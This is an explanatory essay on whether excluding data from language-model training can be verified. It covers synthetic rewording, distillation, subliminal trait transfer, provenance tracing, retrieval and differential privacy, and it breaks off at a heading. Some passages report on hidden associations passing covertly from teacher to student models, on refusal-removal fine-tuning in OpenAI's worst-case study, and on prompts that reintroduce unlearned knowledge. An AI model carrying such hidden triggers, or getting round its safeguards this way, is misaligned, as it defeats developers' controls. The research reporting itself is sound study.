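In 2023, rewording a whole dataset was a way to cheat on a test, but it has since become a standard way to make pretraining data, because developers want more good text than the web supplies. NVIDIA trained the model described in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) on 25 trillion tokens. It used five prompts to have Alibaba's model Qwen3-30B-A3B reword web pages collected between 2013 and 2025, which produced 2.1 trillion new tokens. Models also translated web pages from nine languages into English, rewrote the English Wikipedia, and expanded mathematical web pages into textbook-style sections.

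Other developers report similar or larger amounts. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) says that the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the 400-billion-weight model Trinity Large, and that about 6.5 trillion of these were reworded web text. If all the synthetic text went into the 20-trillion-token mixture from which the developers drew their training data, it made up about two-fifths of that mixture. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes translating whole English documents into twelve Indian languages.

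Question-and-answer rewordings of web pages seem to teach a model about as much as the pages themselves. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the paper on Steerling-8B, compares two training runs that started from the same pretrained model and added 10 billion tokens. The general text was real web pages in one run and question-and-answer versions of the same pages in the other. The MMLU score rose from 29.8% to 37.6% with the real pages and to 37.0% with the rewordings. MMLU measures broad knowledge, so the result doesn't show how often a particular fact survives rewording.

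Rewriting can multiply a filter's mistakes. If the filter misses one page about Varga, a pipeline with five prompts may add five more versions of it. Developers also repeat the data they consider best. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), which documents the Soofi S model, reports that the first phase of training used the high-quality and synthetic web text two to six times. If the student trained on each of the six versions of the page twice, it would encounter the birthplace twelve times.

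The order of filtering and translation matters too. An English keyword filter that runs before translation would miss a German article about Varga that is later translated into English. If the pipeline translates English text into Hindi, the same filter fails when it runs after translation, because the Hindi version contains none of the keywords. A developer would have to filter both the originals and the rewritten text, and an outsider would need commitments to both datasets to check the filtering.

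### Facts that come from the writer

When a model rewords a page, most of the information comes from the page. *BeyondWeb* (2025), which describes the method that Trinity's data builds on, counts the rewordings as adding no new knowledge from the internet. That is a reasonable approximation, but the model doing the rewording may correct an error or add a date it learned in its own training.

Other synthetic data is designed to draw on the knowledge of the model that generates it. For one dataset in *Nemotron 3 Nano*, NVIDIA gave a larger Qwen3 model, with 235 billion weights, a scientific web page and asked it to write a difficult question that a reader could answer without the page. NVIDIA then gave the model only the question, so its reasoning and answer came from its weights, and therefore from training data that Alibaba has not published. NVIDIA trained on 4.3 million of these examples,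 about 31.7 billion tokens. One stated purpose was to strengthen connections between advanced topics that rarely appear together on the web.

Synthetic data can reintroduce knowledge that a developer meant to exclude. A capable writer model might connect the schoolfriend's memoir with the trade directory and state in a synthetic article that Varga was born in Szeged. A student model too weak to make the connection could then learn the birthplace from the article. This can happen even if the writer never trained on the biography, so deleting the biography from both models' datasets would not prevent it.

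### What a teacher's probabilities reveal

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to copy another, the teacher. The student may train on text that the teacher wrote, which is one kind of synthetic data, or on the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible next token. The probabilities convey much more. Suppose the training text reads "Varga was born in a small house by the river." After the word "in", a teacher trained on the biography might give "Szeged" a probability of 60%, and training pushes the student towards the same prediction although the text never names the town.

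The teacher need not write any of the training text. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used a common method in which the student continues ordinary web documents and the teacher only scores the student's words. An auditor who searched the documents and continuations would find nothing the teacher wrote. To cover this kind of training, a commitment would have to include the teacher's weights or probabilities as well as the text.

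### Traits that pass through number sequences

Filtering what the teacher writes might seem to solve the problem. Subliminal learning is a reason for doubt. Alex Cloud and colleagues first described it in 2025, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

1. The researchers instruct a teacher to love cats and ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
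2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a student, which starts from the same model as the teacher, on 10,000 of the remaining sequences.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's animal. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, an open model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training on the number sequences and 50.4% afterwards, although a person reading the sequences would find no reference to wolves.

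Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem. As Tang and colleagues summarize it, under suitable conditions, training on a teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights in a direction aligned with the teacher's. A simplified version, for small changes and a squared-error loss, takes only a few lines. Let θ be the shared starting weights and θ + Δ the teacher's weights. For an input x, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about J(x)Δ, where J(x) records how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. One step of training to imitate the teacher, with step size η, then changes the student's weights by

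δ = η · average of J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ.

Comparing the directions of the two changes gives

δ · Δ = η · average of |J(x)Δ|² ≥ 0.

The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction or at right angles to it, but never away from it, whatever the inputs are about. If the teacher got its trait from one small training step, the student's step also strengthens the trait or leaves it unchanged. The calculation doesn't show how far the student moves. The student can pick up only the part of Δ that affects the teacher's outputs on the training inputs. A birthplace that influences the teacher only when a prompt mentions Varga would hardly affect the number sequences it generates. The argument fails when the models start from different weights, because the gap between their outputs is then no longer J(x)Δ.

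### How far subliminal learning reaches

The effect is fragile. In the wolf test, the student had the same standard instructions during training and testing. When Nief and colleagues removed these instructions for the test, the student named wolves only 12.9% of the time. They obtained the effect with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did find transfer after training all the weights of a much smaller model, so LoRA can't fully explain it. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports meaningful transfer in only one of four models when the researchers used an instruction to give the teacher its preference.

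Tang and colleagues also tested whether the teacher and student must share their starting weights. They trained many students on number sequences and counted a run as a success if the student favoured the teacher's animal more than any student in a control group did. When the teacher and student came from the same pretrained model, 97% of runs succeeded, and the animal's probability rose by a median of 35.3 percentage points in the successful runs. When the models had the same design but different starting weights and a different order of training data, 19% succeeded, with a median increase of 0.8 points. One increase reached 61 points, so strong transfer between models with different starting weights is unusual but possible.

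Almost all of this work concerns simple preferences, which a short instruction could also produce. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a new skill could pass from teacher to student in the same way. The researchers randomly generated a small neural network, so that no pretraining data could have described it, and trained a teacher on 50,000 examples to predict its outputs. The teacher then continued lists of words and answered general questions. The researchers removed digits and any words connected with the task from this text, then trained a student from the same base model on the rest.

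The scores are R² values, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means always guessing the average. The teacher scored 0.92, the student 0.38 and a simple linear formula 0.27. The student reached 0.38 only when it trained on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens, and a student that trained on the text alone scored 0.00. In a second task, counting letters, training on text alone raised accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%, but the base model already had some of that skill.

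The most worrying result for exclusion in *Beyond Owls* involves a teacher model trained to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences, again using the teacher's probabilities, answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and never for prompts with male names or no names. A hidden association between a name and a response can therefore pass through unrelated data.

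Varga's birthplace is also an association between a name and a response, but it is much more specific, and a textbook contains thousands of independent associations like it. None of these studies tested whether a body of facts can pass through unrelated text. Dubiński and colleagues' student model recovered a rough version of a function defined by 420 numbers, which is far less than the contents of a textbook. Paraphrases and synthetic articles still spread facts far more efficiently than unrelated text does.

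### Knowledge that distillation leaves behind

Distillation can also fail to pass on knowledge that the teacher still holds. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, then used machine unlearning to suppress its Korean. The model relearned Korean quickly when fine-tuned on Korean text, which suggests that its weights still held much of the language.

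The researchers then trained a new student, with random starting weights, to match the suppressed model's probabilities. The student relearned Korean much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained only on the English data. They got similar results when they tried to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, though in that experiment distillation worked less well when the unlearning method had worked poorly on the teacher.

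Lee and colleagues also trained two models to copy one that had never seen Korean. One of the two already knew Korean, and the other started from random weights. Both learned to give nearly the same answers as the model they copied, but the one that had known Korean relearned it much faster. A model's answers are therefore a poor guide to what its weights hold, which also depends on its training history.

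In an experiment with small models, Lee and colleagues distilled a student from a teacher whose Korean they had deliberately suppressed. They used unlabelled pretraining text, which would have included Korean documents, so a developer using their method could not prove that Korean was absent from the student's data. The student still learned little Korean, because the suppressed teacher's predictions on those documents carried so little information. An ordinary teacher would have passed on much more Korean.

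These results suggest that the student's starting weights matter. The subliminal effect is strongest when both models come from the same base, and developers often create that situation by using one version of a model to write fine-tuning data for the next. A student trained from fresh weights mostly picks up what is explicit in the teacher's text and probabilities.

### Tracing the models behind the data

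Models now write, translate and select so much training data that a dataset's origin is best described as a provenance graph, whose nodes are datasets and models. An arrow leads from each dataset to every model trained on it, and from each model to every dataset it wrote, translated, labelled or filtered. An arrow also leads from each model to any model initialized with its weights.

The exclusion claim then has to be recursive. A model's ancestry excludes the biography if the biography is absent from the model's own training data, and if the same holds for the ancestry of every model that contributed to that data or supplied the starting weights. Consider three models:

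| Model | Its training data | Contains text of the biography? | Says that Varga was born in Szeged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A web crawl | Yes | Yes |
| B | Library books and encyclopedia articles written by A | No | Yes, in an article by A |
| C | Licensed news and study questions written by B | No | Yes, in an answer by B |

C's developer can prove that the biography is absent from C's dataset. If B's developer cooperates, the two can also prove that it is absent from B's training data. The fact still reaches C, because A learned it from the biography and wrote it into an article used to train B, and B repeated it in an answer when writing C's study questions. Only a proof that goes back two steps, to A's web crawl, can show that the fact came from the biography.

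Replacing A with a model whose data lacks the biography would close that route. Deleting A's articles about Varga from B's dataset would be easier, but A might also mention her in an article about Hungarian universities, so the developer would again have to filter by topic. Even a complete recursive proof would not cover paraphrases written by people. If the library books include a history of chemistry whose author took the fact from the biography, the fact reaches B without passing through any model.

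A failed recursive check doesn't show that C knows the fact either. A may not have retained the birthplace, or its output may never have mentioned Varga. Nearly every model useful for generating training text has been trained on a web crawl, so the recursive check will fail for almost any published document, and a developer would have to test C directly instead.

### Where the tracing stops

In practice, the graph soon leads to a model whose training data outsiders cannot examine. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model that took about 70% of its 12.5-trillion-token corpus from NVIDIA's public datasets. Many of those datasets contain text that Alibaba's Qwen3 models wrote or reworded, and Alibaba has published Qwen3's weights but not its training data. Soofi S also relies on NVIDIA's web datasets. Its developers list every source and its share of the mixture, and they estimate that outsiders could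 rebuild about 99% of it. Even with this unusual openness, rebuilding the mixture would not reveal what Qwen3 had learned before it reworded the pages.

One advantage of this concentration is that if Alibaba published a commitment to Qwen3's training data and agreed to answer queries about it, the developers of all these models could extend their proofs back to that data. Companies already track such ancestry for legal reasons. *EngGPT2* (2026) notes that one NVIDIA dataset contains examples generated by Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, and that anyone who distributes a model trained on it must follow those models' licences. A similar rule could require commitments to be passed along with the data. Such a requirement would be hardest to apply to teacher models sold only through an API, because outsiders would lack the weights they need to check the training record.

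Web text of unknown authorship is harder to handle. A person, a chatbot or both may have written a page collected in 2025, and usually nobody recorded which. The graph then shows no arrow leading into the dataset, even though a model may have written part of it. A developer can avoid much of this uncertainty by using only text from before chatbots became common, as Levine and colleagues did when they pretrained talkie. But the graph for talkie's chat version still includes the language model that judged its answers, and everything that model trained on.

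## What changes when the model can search or read documents?

Suppose a developer has traced every dataset and teacher model, and the finished weights hold nothing about Ilona Varga's birthplace. A chatbot built on those weights can still look the town up on the web and answer "Szeged". The exclusion proof is still correct because it is about the history of the weights, but the answer also depends on text the system read after training.

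The data-processing inequality makes the gap exact. Let W be the weights, A the answer, and C the context, meaning everything in front of the model when it answers, such as the user's prompt and any retrieved pages. The model computes A from W and C, plus random choices that have nothing to do with the fact S. It follows that

I(S;A) ≤ I(S;W) + I(S;C|W).

Excluding data from training can at best reduce I(S;W), the information the weights contain about a fact S, to zero. It does not limit I(S;C|W), the information the context adds beyond what the weights contain. If the weights leave 1,024 equally likely birthplaces for a person, a retrieved page that names Szeged as the birthplace supplies all 10 missing bits.

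The context can also add more information about S than it contains by itself. Suppose the model trained on one of the two letters that reveal Varga's side of the Tisza only when combined, and a user pastes in the other. I(S;W) and I(S;C) are then both 0, but I(S;C|W) is 1 bit. An auditor could correctly clear the weights and a filter could correctly pass the prompt, and the model's answer could still rule out half of the places.

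### Defining the missing concept in the prompt

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "ununlearning" for this problem, in which the prompt puts knowledge into a model that has unlearned it or never learned it. The paper is about machine unlearning, but its argument also applies to excluding data from training, because even perfect unlearning could only produce a model equivalent to one that never trained on the data.

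"UnUnlearning" divides knowledge into axioms, the smallest units, and theorems, which follow from axioms. In its example, anything with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a big striped cat is a tiger, and a big striped animal that gallops is a zebra. To stop a model from discussing tigers, a developer can remove the concept "tiger", but has to leave "big" and "striped" because the model needs them for zebras. A user can then write that a tiger is a big striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again.

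Ununlearning works on a concept because a short definition, made of parts the model already has, is enough to restore it. A birthplace is closer to an axiom and can't be restored by a definition, so the context has to contain either the fact or clues that imply it. A user who can define a tiger already knows what a tiger is, so ununlearning gives that user little unless the model can work out consequences that the user can't. The problem is more serious when the missing text comes from somebody else, for example through a search tool.

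Shumailov and colleagues conclude that unlearning cannot regulate content by itself and that developers must also filter a model's inputs and outputs. They don't expect filters to be sufficient either, since whether a request is harmful can depend on its context. If the model is trained to refuse, its refusals can show a malicious user which recipes are worth pursuing. The paper illustrates these points with examples and does not measure how often reintroduction succeeds.

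### A test with the passage supplied

O'Brien and colleagues tested how access to a document changes what their filtered models, which have 6.9 billion weights, can answer. They took 1,000 abstracts from the research papers behind WMDP-Bio and had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. They wanted questions that an expert could answer from memory and a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. Each model took the test closed-book, with only the question, and open-book, with the abstract in the prompt.

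The filtered model scored close to random guessing on the closed-book test, but it came close to its unfiltered counterpart on the open-book test, where the prompt included a relevant passage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest the small remaining gap may exist because a model does best when it can combine the passage with knowledge in its weights. They compare the open-book test to a search system with perfect retrieval, since the passage was always the right one and nothing in the prompt contradicted it. A real search tool returns irrelevant and conflicting pages, so the test probably overstates how easily a filtered model could find and use such information on the open web.

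Adding circuit breakers after training partly protected filtered models, making them less likely to answer correctly even when given the abstract. But no defence that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied passages.

It is unclear how much understanding the open-book questions required. The instructions to Claude, which O'Brien and colleagues published, asked for challenging questions that require deep understanding and solid background knowledge, and a non-expert would probably not find such questions trivial. If the questions were easy, the filtered model only had to find the relevant sentence, but if they were hard, a good deal of background in biology must have survived the filter.

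### What a model must know to use a passage

A model needs very little knowledge to use a page that states a chemist's birthplace. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues tested this kind of case in *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026). Before training, they replaced the names of people, places and other entities with numbered placeholders. "Ilona Varga was born in Szeged" would become a statement that a numbered person was born in a numbered place. For each model design, they trained one model on the anonymized text and a matched model on the original. The models had up to 3 billion weights and were trained on up to 20 billion tokens.

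The anonymized models almost completely lost the ability to recall facts without access to documents, but they did better than the ordinary models when a search program supplied passages from Wikipedia. The table gives the scores for models with 1.7 billion weights trained on 10 billion tokens.

| Test | Ordinary model | Anonymized model |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER (checking claims against evidence) | 79.6 | 84.2 |
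| NQ (answering questions) | 35.7 | 44.9 |
| TriviaQA (answering trivia questions) | 52.8 | 63.4 |

Cohen and colleagues attribute the gains to the anonymized models relying more on the evidence and less on memory. These models also declined to answer more often, for example on 19% of the NQ questions instead of 11%. The results depend on extra training, which both kinds of model received on each test's practice examples. They also depend on a system that, for the anonymized models, replaced names with placeholders in each question and passage, then restored the names in the answer.

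A model can use a document about named people and places without already knowing facts about them, and not knowing them may even help. Excluding a whole subject from training also removes background knowledge that anonymized text keeps, such as what a chemist or a pharmacy is. Medical papers are written for readers who know what the kidneys do. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models, which had trouble telling branches of medicine apart, would probably get less out of such a paper than an unfiltered model would. A model with a search tool can look up the terms it doesn't know, and then the terms in their definitions, but each lookup makes the context longer and adds another chance of error.

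Long contexts are hard even for models that have all their background knowledge. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang et al., 2026) contains 1,899 tasks built around 500 documents whose contents models could not have learned in training, or were very unlikely to have. One document describes the legal system of a fictional country, and the model has to decide cases under it. Others are manuals for new products, or experimental data from which the model must infer a law. The inputs average about 10,400 tokens and run up to 65,000.

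Without the document, the model that Dou and colleagues tested solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With it, ten leading models solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Failures often occurred because the models ignored the document. The follow-up *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (July 2026) supports this reading, since it traced 95.5% of the requirements it examined to something in the task or the document. It also found that twelve existing methods for handling context gave limited gains over supplying the whole text.

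These scores are from early 2026, and newer models may do much better. They are also weak evidence about the effect of excluding training data, because the models had ordinary training, and a model that has read a great deal of real law has a head start on a fictional legal system. O'Brien and colleagues tested filtered models on short questions, while Dou and colleagues tested ordinary models on long tasks. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of a filtered model and an otherwise identical unfiltered one on long tasks with documents supplied.

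### What the model adds to a search engine

O'Brien and colleagues reply to the worry about retrieval by arguing that if a model can find harmful text with a search tool, a person can use the same tool without the model. The model therefore probably gives that person little extra help. By this argument, the open-book result matters less than it seems to.

Whether the reply succeeds depends on how much the model contributes by finding, combining and explaining documents. Suppose that 100 amateur historians try to find Varga's birthplace, no single web page states it, and they get the following (invented) results:

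| Help available | Historians who succeed |
|---|---|
| Search engine only | 10 |
| Search engine and a filtered model | 40 |
| Search engine and an unfiltered model | 45 |

The filtered model adds 30 successes to what people could do alone, and the exclusion prevents only 5. The reply would be right if people using the filtered model had close to 10 successes instead of 40. The benefit of exclusion depends on how the filtered model compares with the unfiltered one. Closed-book scores don't measure either difference, and neither does a multiple-choice test with the abstract supplied, because it includes no people and leaves out the search.

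The reply is most convincing when one searchable page states the fact in plain words. It is weaker when the information is spread across many documents, or is in a language or technical vocabulary the person can't read. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment worked only from public sources and still needed about three years. An assistant that quickly read and compared those sources might have saved them much of that time, even if its weights contained nothing about weapons.

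Current AI agents do this kind of work by searching, reading the pages they find, and using what they learn to write the next query. An agent looking for Varga's birthplace might find the schoolfriend's memoir, search for the uncle it mentions, and find the trade directory. A model without tools would have to connect these two clues inside its weights, which was unreliable in the experiments on out-of-context reasoning. Those failures are a poor guide to what the agent can do, because it has both documents in its context and can write out each step.

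### OpenAI's worst-case study

Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested how capable the model could become with browsing and further training. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) removed the model's tendency to refuse requests and trained it further in biology with access to a web browser. They then compared it with OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below its "High" risk level, and with other developers' open models.

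On OpenAI's four biology benchmarks, the modified model beat o3 by one point on Tacit Knowledge and did worse on ProtocolQA, Gryphon Free Response and TroubleshootingBench. On four tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and about 3 to 5 points better than the open model DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified model did not reach the High level.

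The study is relevant to exclusion because OpenAI had also filtered harmful material, especially on hazardous biology, out of the pretraining data and cut several biology datasets to about half their size. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model without this cut, and found that they did about equally well on general and biology benchmarks. Most of the gains from the further biology training came from removing refusals and from the browser.

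This is weak evidence about strict exclusion. Removing half of a dataset still leaves about half of the documents that state a given fact, and the two models may differ in other ways. Wallace and colleagues also did not test whether training on the removed documents would have made the model more capable. But the result shows that a developer can truthfully report reducing its biology data even if the reduction had little effect on what the model can do.

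How much the browser helped depended on the subject. In cybersecurity contests, the model didn't try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Most failures came from poor general skills, such as misjudging time limits or giving up too early. Search helps when the model lacks information, which is also the only thing that excluding data from training can withhold.

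Wallace and colleagues had to block websites during the tests so that the model couldn't look up the answers. For ProtocolQA, they blocked certain sources, including a site that hosts laboratory protocols. For the hacking challenges, they blocked every domain they could find with solutions. A deployed system has no such blocks unless its operator adds them.

### Controls for the whole system

An exclusion proof can still support a claim about the weights alone. If the filter also removed text from which the model could infer the target knowledge, and the model shows no sign of that knowledge in closed-book tests, the developer can argue that the model does not supply it unless somebody provides it. A claim about the deployed system has to cover every other way text can reach the model, including search results and documents.

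| Where the text comes from | What the operator can do |
|---|---|
| A fixed library of documents | Commit to the library, prove the exclusion for it as for training data, and repeat this after every update |
| Live web search | Block sites, screen retrieved pages and keep a record of searches |
| The user's own prompt | Screen prompts and answers |
| Anything, when users run published weights themselves | Nothing after release |

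A proof about a fixed library misses paraphrases, just as a proof about training data does. Nobody can commit in advance to what the live web will contain or what a user will type, so for those sources the operator has to rely on filters that sometimes fail.

Excluding hazardous documents from training is still useful when an agent's filters can block both hazardous documents and hazardous answers from its weights, because those filters can fail. When one does, a model with the knowledge in its weights can answer at once, while a model trained without it still needs to find the right document. Exclusion matters more for published weights, where the operator's filters are absent, but it can be undone there. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026), which studied models trained on protein sequences, found that the effects of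 filtering training data could be reversed at relatively low cost and recommends controlling access to models or data as well.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a filtered model's ability to use documents can be an advantage when the developer keeps the weights private. The developer could keep sensitive but legitimate material in a separate database and connect the model to it only for trusted users, such as verified researchers. Other users would get the same model without the database, but the developer would still have to screen their web searches and prompts.

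## Does differential privacy limit what a model knows?

An exclusion proof covers only the documents that a developer chose to exclude. Differential privacy, which Dwork proposed as an alternative to preventing every disclosure, covers every record in the training data, whether or not anyone has identified it as sensitive. It guarantees that adding or removing any one record changes the probability distribution over trained models only slightly.

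The definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record. Let M be the training algorithm, including its random choices, and let Z be any set of models that M could produce. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all such D, D′ and Z,

P(M(D) in Z) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) in Z) + δ.

Suppose Z contains the models that answer "Szeged" when asked where Ilona Varga was born, and D has one record with the answer while D′ has none. If 1% of the models trained on D′ would answer "Szeged", then with ε = 2 at most about 7.4% of the models trained on D would, plus a tiny extra probability allowed by δ. A smaller ε gives a stricter guarantee.

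The privacy unit is whatever counts as one record, such as a sentence, a document or everything one person wrote. A guarantee of ε = 2 per sentence is much weaker than one of ε = 2 per person.

Developers usually obtain the guarantee with a modified form of training called DP-SGD. For each example in a batch, the program computes a separate gradient, which shows how to change the weights to reduce the loss on that example. If the gradient is longer than a fixed limit C, the program shrinks it to length C. It then adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise to every entry. In the form that Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling*, gives, one step is

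new weights = old weights − η · (sum of clipped gradients + noise),

where η is the step size and the noise has standard deviation σC. Clipping stops any single example from pushing the weights far, and the noise hides a push of that size. An accounting program then works out ε and δ for the whole run.

Differential privacy seems to provide the guarantee that exclusion proofs lack. Its limit on a record's influence holds even if the record was in the data, in any wording or language, so nobody has to find the record first. The limit also holds for every question a user might ask and every way of examining the weights. Differential privacy is closest to the counterfactual kind among the six kinds of exclusion, and Cohen bases a theorem about copyright on it. An outsider would still need evidence that the developer clipped the gradients and added the noise as declared, which is another claim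 about the training run.

### From one record to several

The definition limits the effect of one record, but several records may state the same fact. To cover them, let D₀ be a dataset with none of these records, D₁ the same dataset with one of them, and so on up to Dₖ. Applying the definition twice gives

P(M(D₂) in Z) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D₁) in Z) + δ ≤ e^(2ε) · P(M(D₀) in Z) + e^ε·δ + δ.

After k steps, the multiplier is e^(kε), and the added terms total δ·(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)). The sum in parentheses has k terms, each at most e^((k−1)ε), so training is (kε, k·e^((k−1)ε)·δ)-differentially private for any group of k records. This is called group privacy.

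In September 2025, for example, Google released VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion weights that it had trained with differential privacy, starting from random weights. The VaultGemma Team's technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a privacy unit of one 1,024-token sequence.

The table shows what the group bound allows if several sequences state the same fact. The last three columns give the highest chance that the model could state the fact correctly, assuming that without those sequences it could only guess. They use a limit on extracting a secret from *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026). If the chance of guessing right is κ, the model's chance is at most the smaller of e^ε·κ and 1 − e^(−ε)·(1 − κ), apart from the δ term.

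| Sequences that state the fact | ε | δ term | A yes-or-no fact | One town out of 1,024 | A ten-digit number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 93% | 0.7% | 1 in 1.2 billion |
| 3 | 6 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 99.9% | 39% | 1 in 17 million |
| 5 | 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% | 1 in 260,000 |
| 12 | 24 | 4.7 | No limit | No limit | No limit |

With 12 sequences, the δ term is greater than 1. No probability can exceed 1, so the bound no longer rules anything out.

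The bound protects facts that are hard to guess much better than facts that are easy to guess. Each sequence can multiply the chance of a right answer by up to 7.4, a gain of 2.9 bits. Four sequences are enough to cover the 10 bits of uncertainty about Varga's birthplace, but not the 33 bits in a ten-digit number.

Che and colleagues include whatever the rest of the corpus reveals in the chance of guessing. If seven harmless documents narrow the birthplace to eight towns, that chance is 1 in 8. One more sequence that names Szeged could then raise the chance to 88% without breaching the guarantee. Clues are therefore a problem for differential privacy too, because the rest of the corpus determines how much a single record still has to supply.

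These figures are the most that Google's published ε and δ allow, and the true limits may be much lower. The general formula starts from one pair of values and ignores how the noise works. Ganesh calculated group guarantees for DP-SGD itself, assuming that an attacker sees the weights after every step. In a standard set-up for training an image classifier, ε grew almost in proportion to k, even when it reached about 50. With the general formula, ε grew exponentially, and at one noise level the usual software reported an infinite ε for groups of nine or more. If VaultGemma behaved the same way, ε for 12 sequences would be somewhat above 24, with δ unchanged.

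Outsiders can't do this calculation exactly. The blog post *Two numbers from VaultGemma* (Dreben, 2026) lists six details that Google has not published, including the probability that a given sequence enters a batch and the version of the accounting software.

### How often a fact must recur

The group bound limits how much a set of records can influence the model, but a loose limit doesn't mean the model will learn anything. In experiments with planted facts, privately trained models often didn't learn the facts at all, even though the bound would have allowed them to learn the facts fully.

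In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted email addresses and phone numbers in fine-tuning data, each between 1 and 50 times. They gave four models of 1 to 2 billion weights the text that came before each value and checked whether the models produced it. Without differential privacy, Gemma 2 2B produced 47% of the values planted five times and 88% of those planted ten times. Gemma 3 1B produced almost none of the values planted ten times, but 62% of those planted 50 times.

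With differential privacy at ε = 5, no model produced any value in 9,600 attempts. For a value that appears 50 times, the basic group bound has an ε of 250, so it excludes nothing. The protection also reduced the models' other abilities. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Gemma 2 2B fell from 87% to 74%, and Llama 3.2 1B fell from 79% to 47%. Guessing would give about 33%.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, tested how often a fact must appear in training before a model learns it. They trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, which appeared between 1 and 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. Without noise, the pretrained model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, it needed 60 appearances per pass. At ε = 13 or below, it learned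 none of the facts, even those that appeared 900 times in total. A GPT-2 that started from random weights needed more repetitions, or failed to learn at all.

Both experiments were small, and Ramesh and colleagues used only five facts for each frequency. VaultGemma trained on far more text, with about 518,000 sequences in an average batch. A larger batch contains more of the sequences that state a common fact, while the noise stays the same size, so these thresholds probably don't apply to VaultGemma. The experiments still show that a developer can't treat a useless bound as evidence that the model knows the fact.

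Noor and colleagues also fine-tuned VaultGemma without differential privacy, and it then produced 46% of the values that appeared 50 times. VaultGemma's guarantee covers only its pretraining data. Conversely, applying differential privacy only during fine-tuning doesn't protect private details that the model may already have memorized in pretraining.

### What VaultGemma learned

Google pretrained VaultGemma on the same mixture of data as Gemma 2, about 13 trillion tokens. To test for memorization, the VaultGemma Team took about a million samples, drawn uniformly across the data sources. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each sample and compared its next 50 tokens with the original. They detected no continuations that matched the original exactly or differed from it by at most 10%. The earlier Gemma models, all trained without differential privacy, had each shown some memorization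 on such tests.

VaultGemma also has much less factual knowledge than comparable models. It scored 11.2 on the TriviaQA questions, compared with 39.8 for Gemma 3 1B and 6.0 for the largest GPT-2. In Google's announcement, also titled *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) judged it about as useful overall as ordinary models from about five years earlier.

Sinha and McKenna write that VaultGemma essentially does not know a fact if only one training sequence contains information about it, but will generally be able to provide the fact if many sequences do. The claim about single sequences is informal, since the formal guarantee would allow one sequence to raise the chance of a correct yes-or-no answer from 50% to 93%. In practice, the effect of one sequence among billions is probably far smaller.

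Ramesh and colleagues measured how much VaultGemma had learned about subjects that many web pages discuss. They gave each model the title of a Wikipedia article, had it write the article, and calculated the percentage of its claims that the real article supported, using another language model to check them.

| Wikipedia articles | VaultGemma (1 billion weights) | Gemma 2 (2 billion) | GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) |
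|---|---|---|---|
| AI topics, articles created after 2020 | 43.2% | 49.4% | 27.7% |
| Science topics, articles created after 2020 | 39.5% | 50.3% | 39.1% |
| Random sample of older articles | 22.0% | 28.7% | 17.6% |

GPT-2 XL could not have trained on text about most of the AI topics, such as the chatbot DeepSeek. VaultGemma's 15-point lead on those topics suggests that it learned about them, although better model design probably accounts for part of the lead. On science topics, VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2 XL, even though its training data probably included the articles. Gemma 2 trained on the same mixture as VaultGemma and did better on all three sets, but it has twice as many weights, so the gap isn't due to privacy alone.

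Models trained with differential privacy also tend to give wrong answers instead of no answer. In the same study's fine-tuning experiments, these models spread their probability over more possible next words and often repeated the same false claims.

### Testing text that occurs many times

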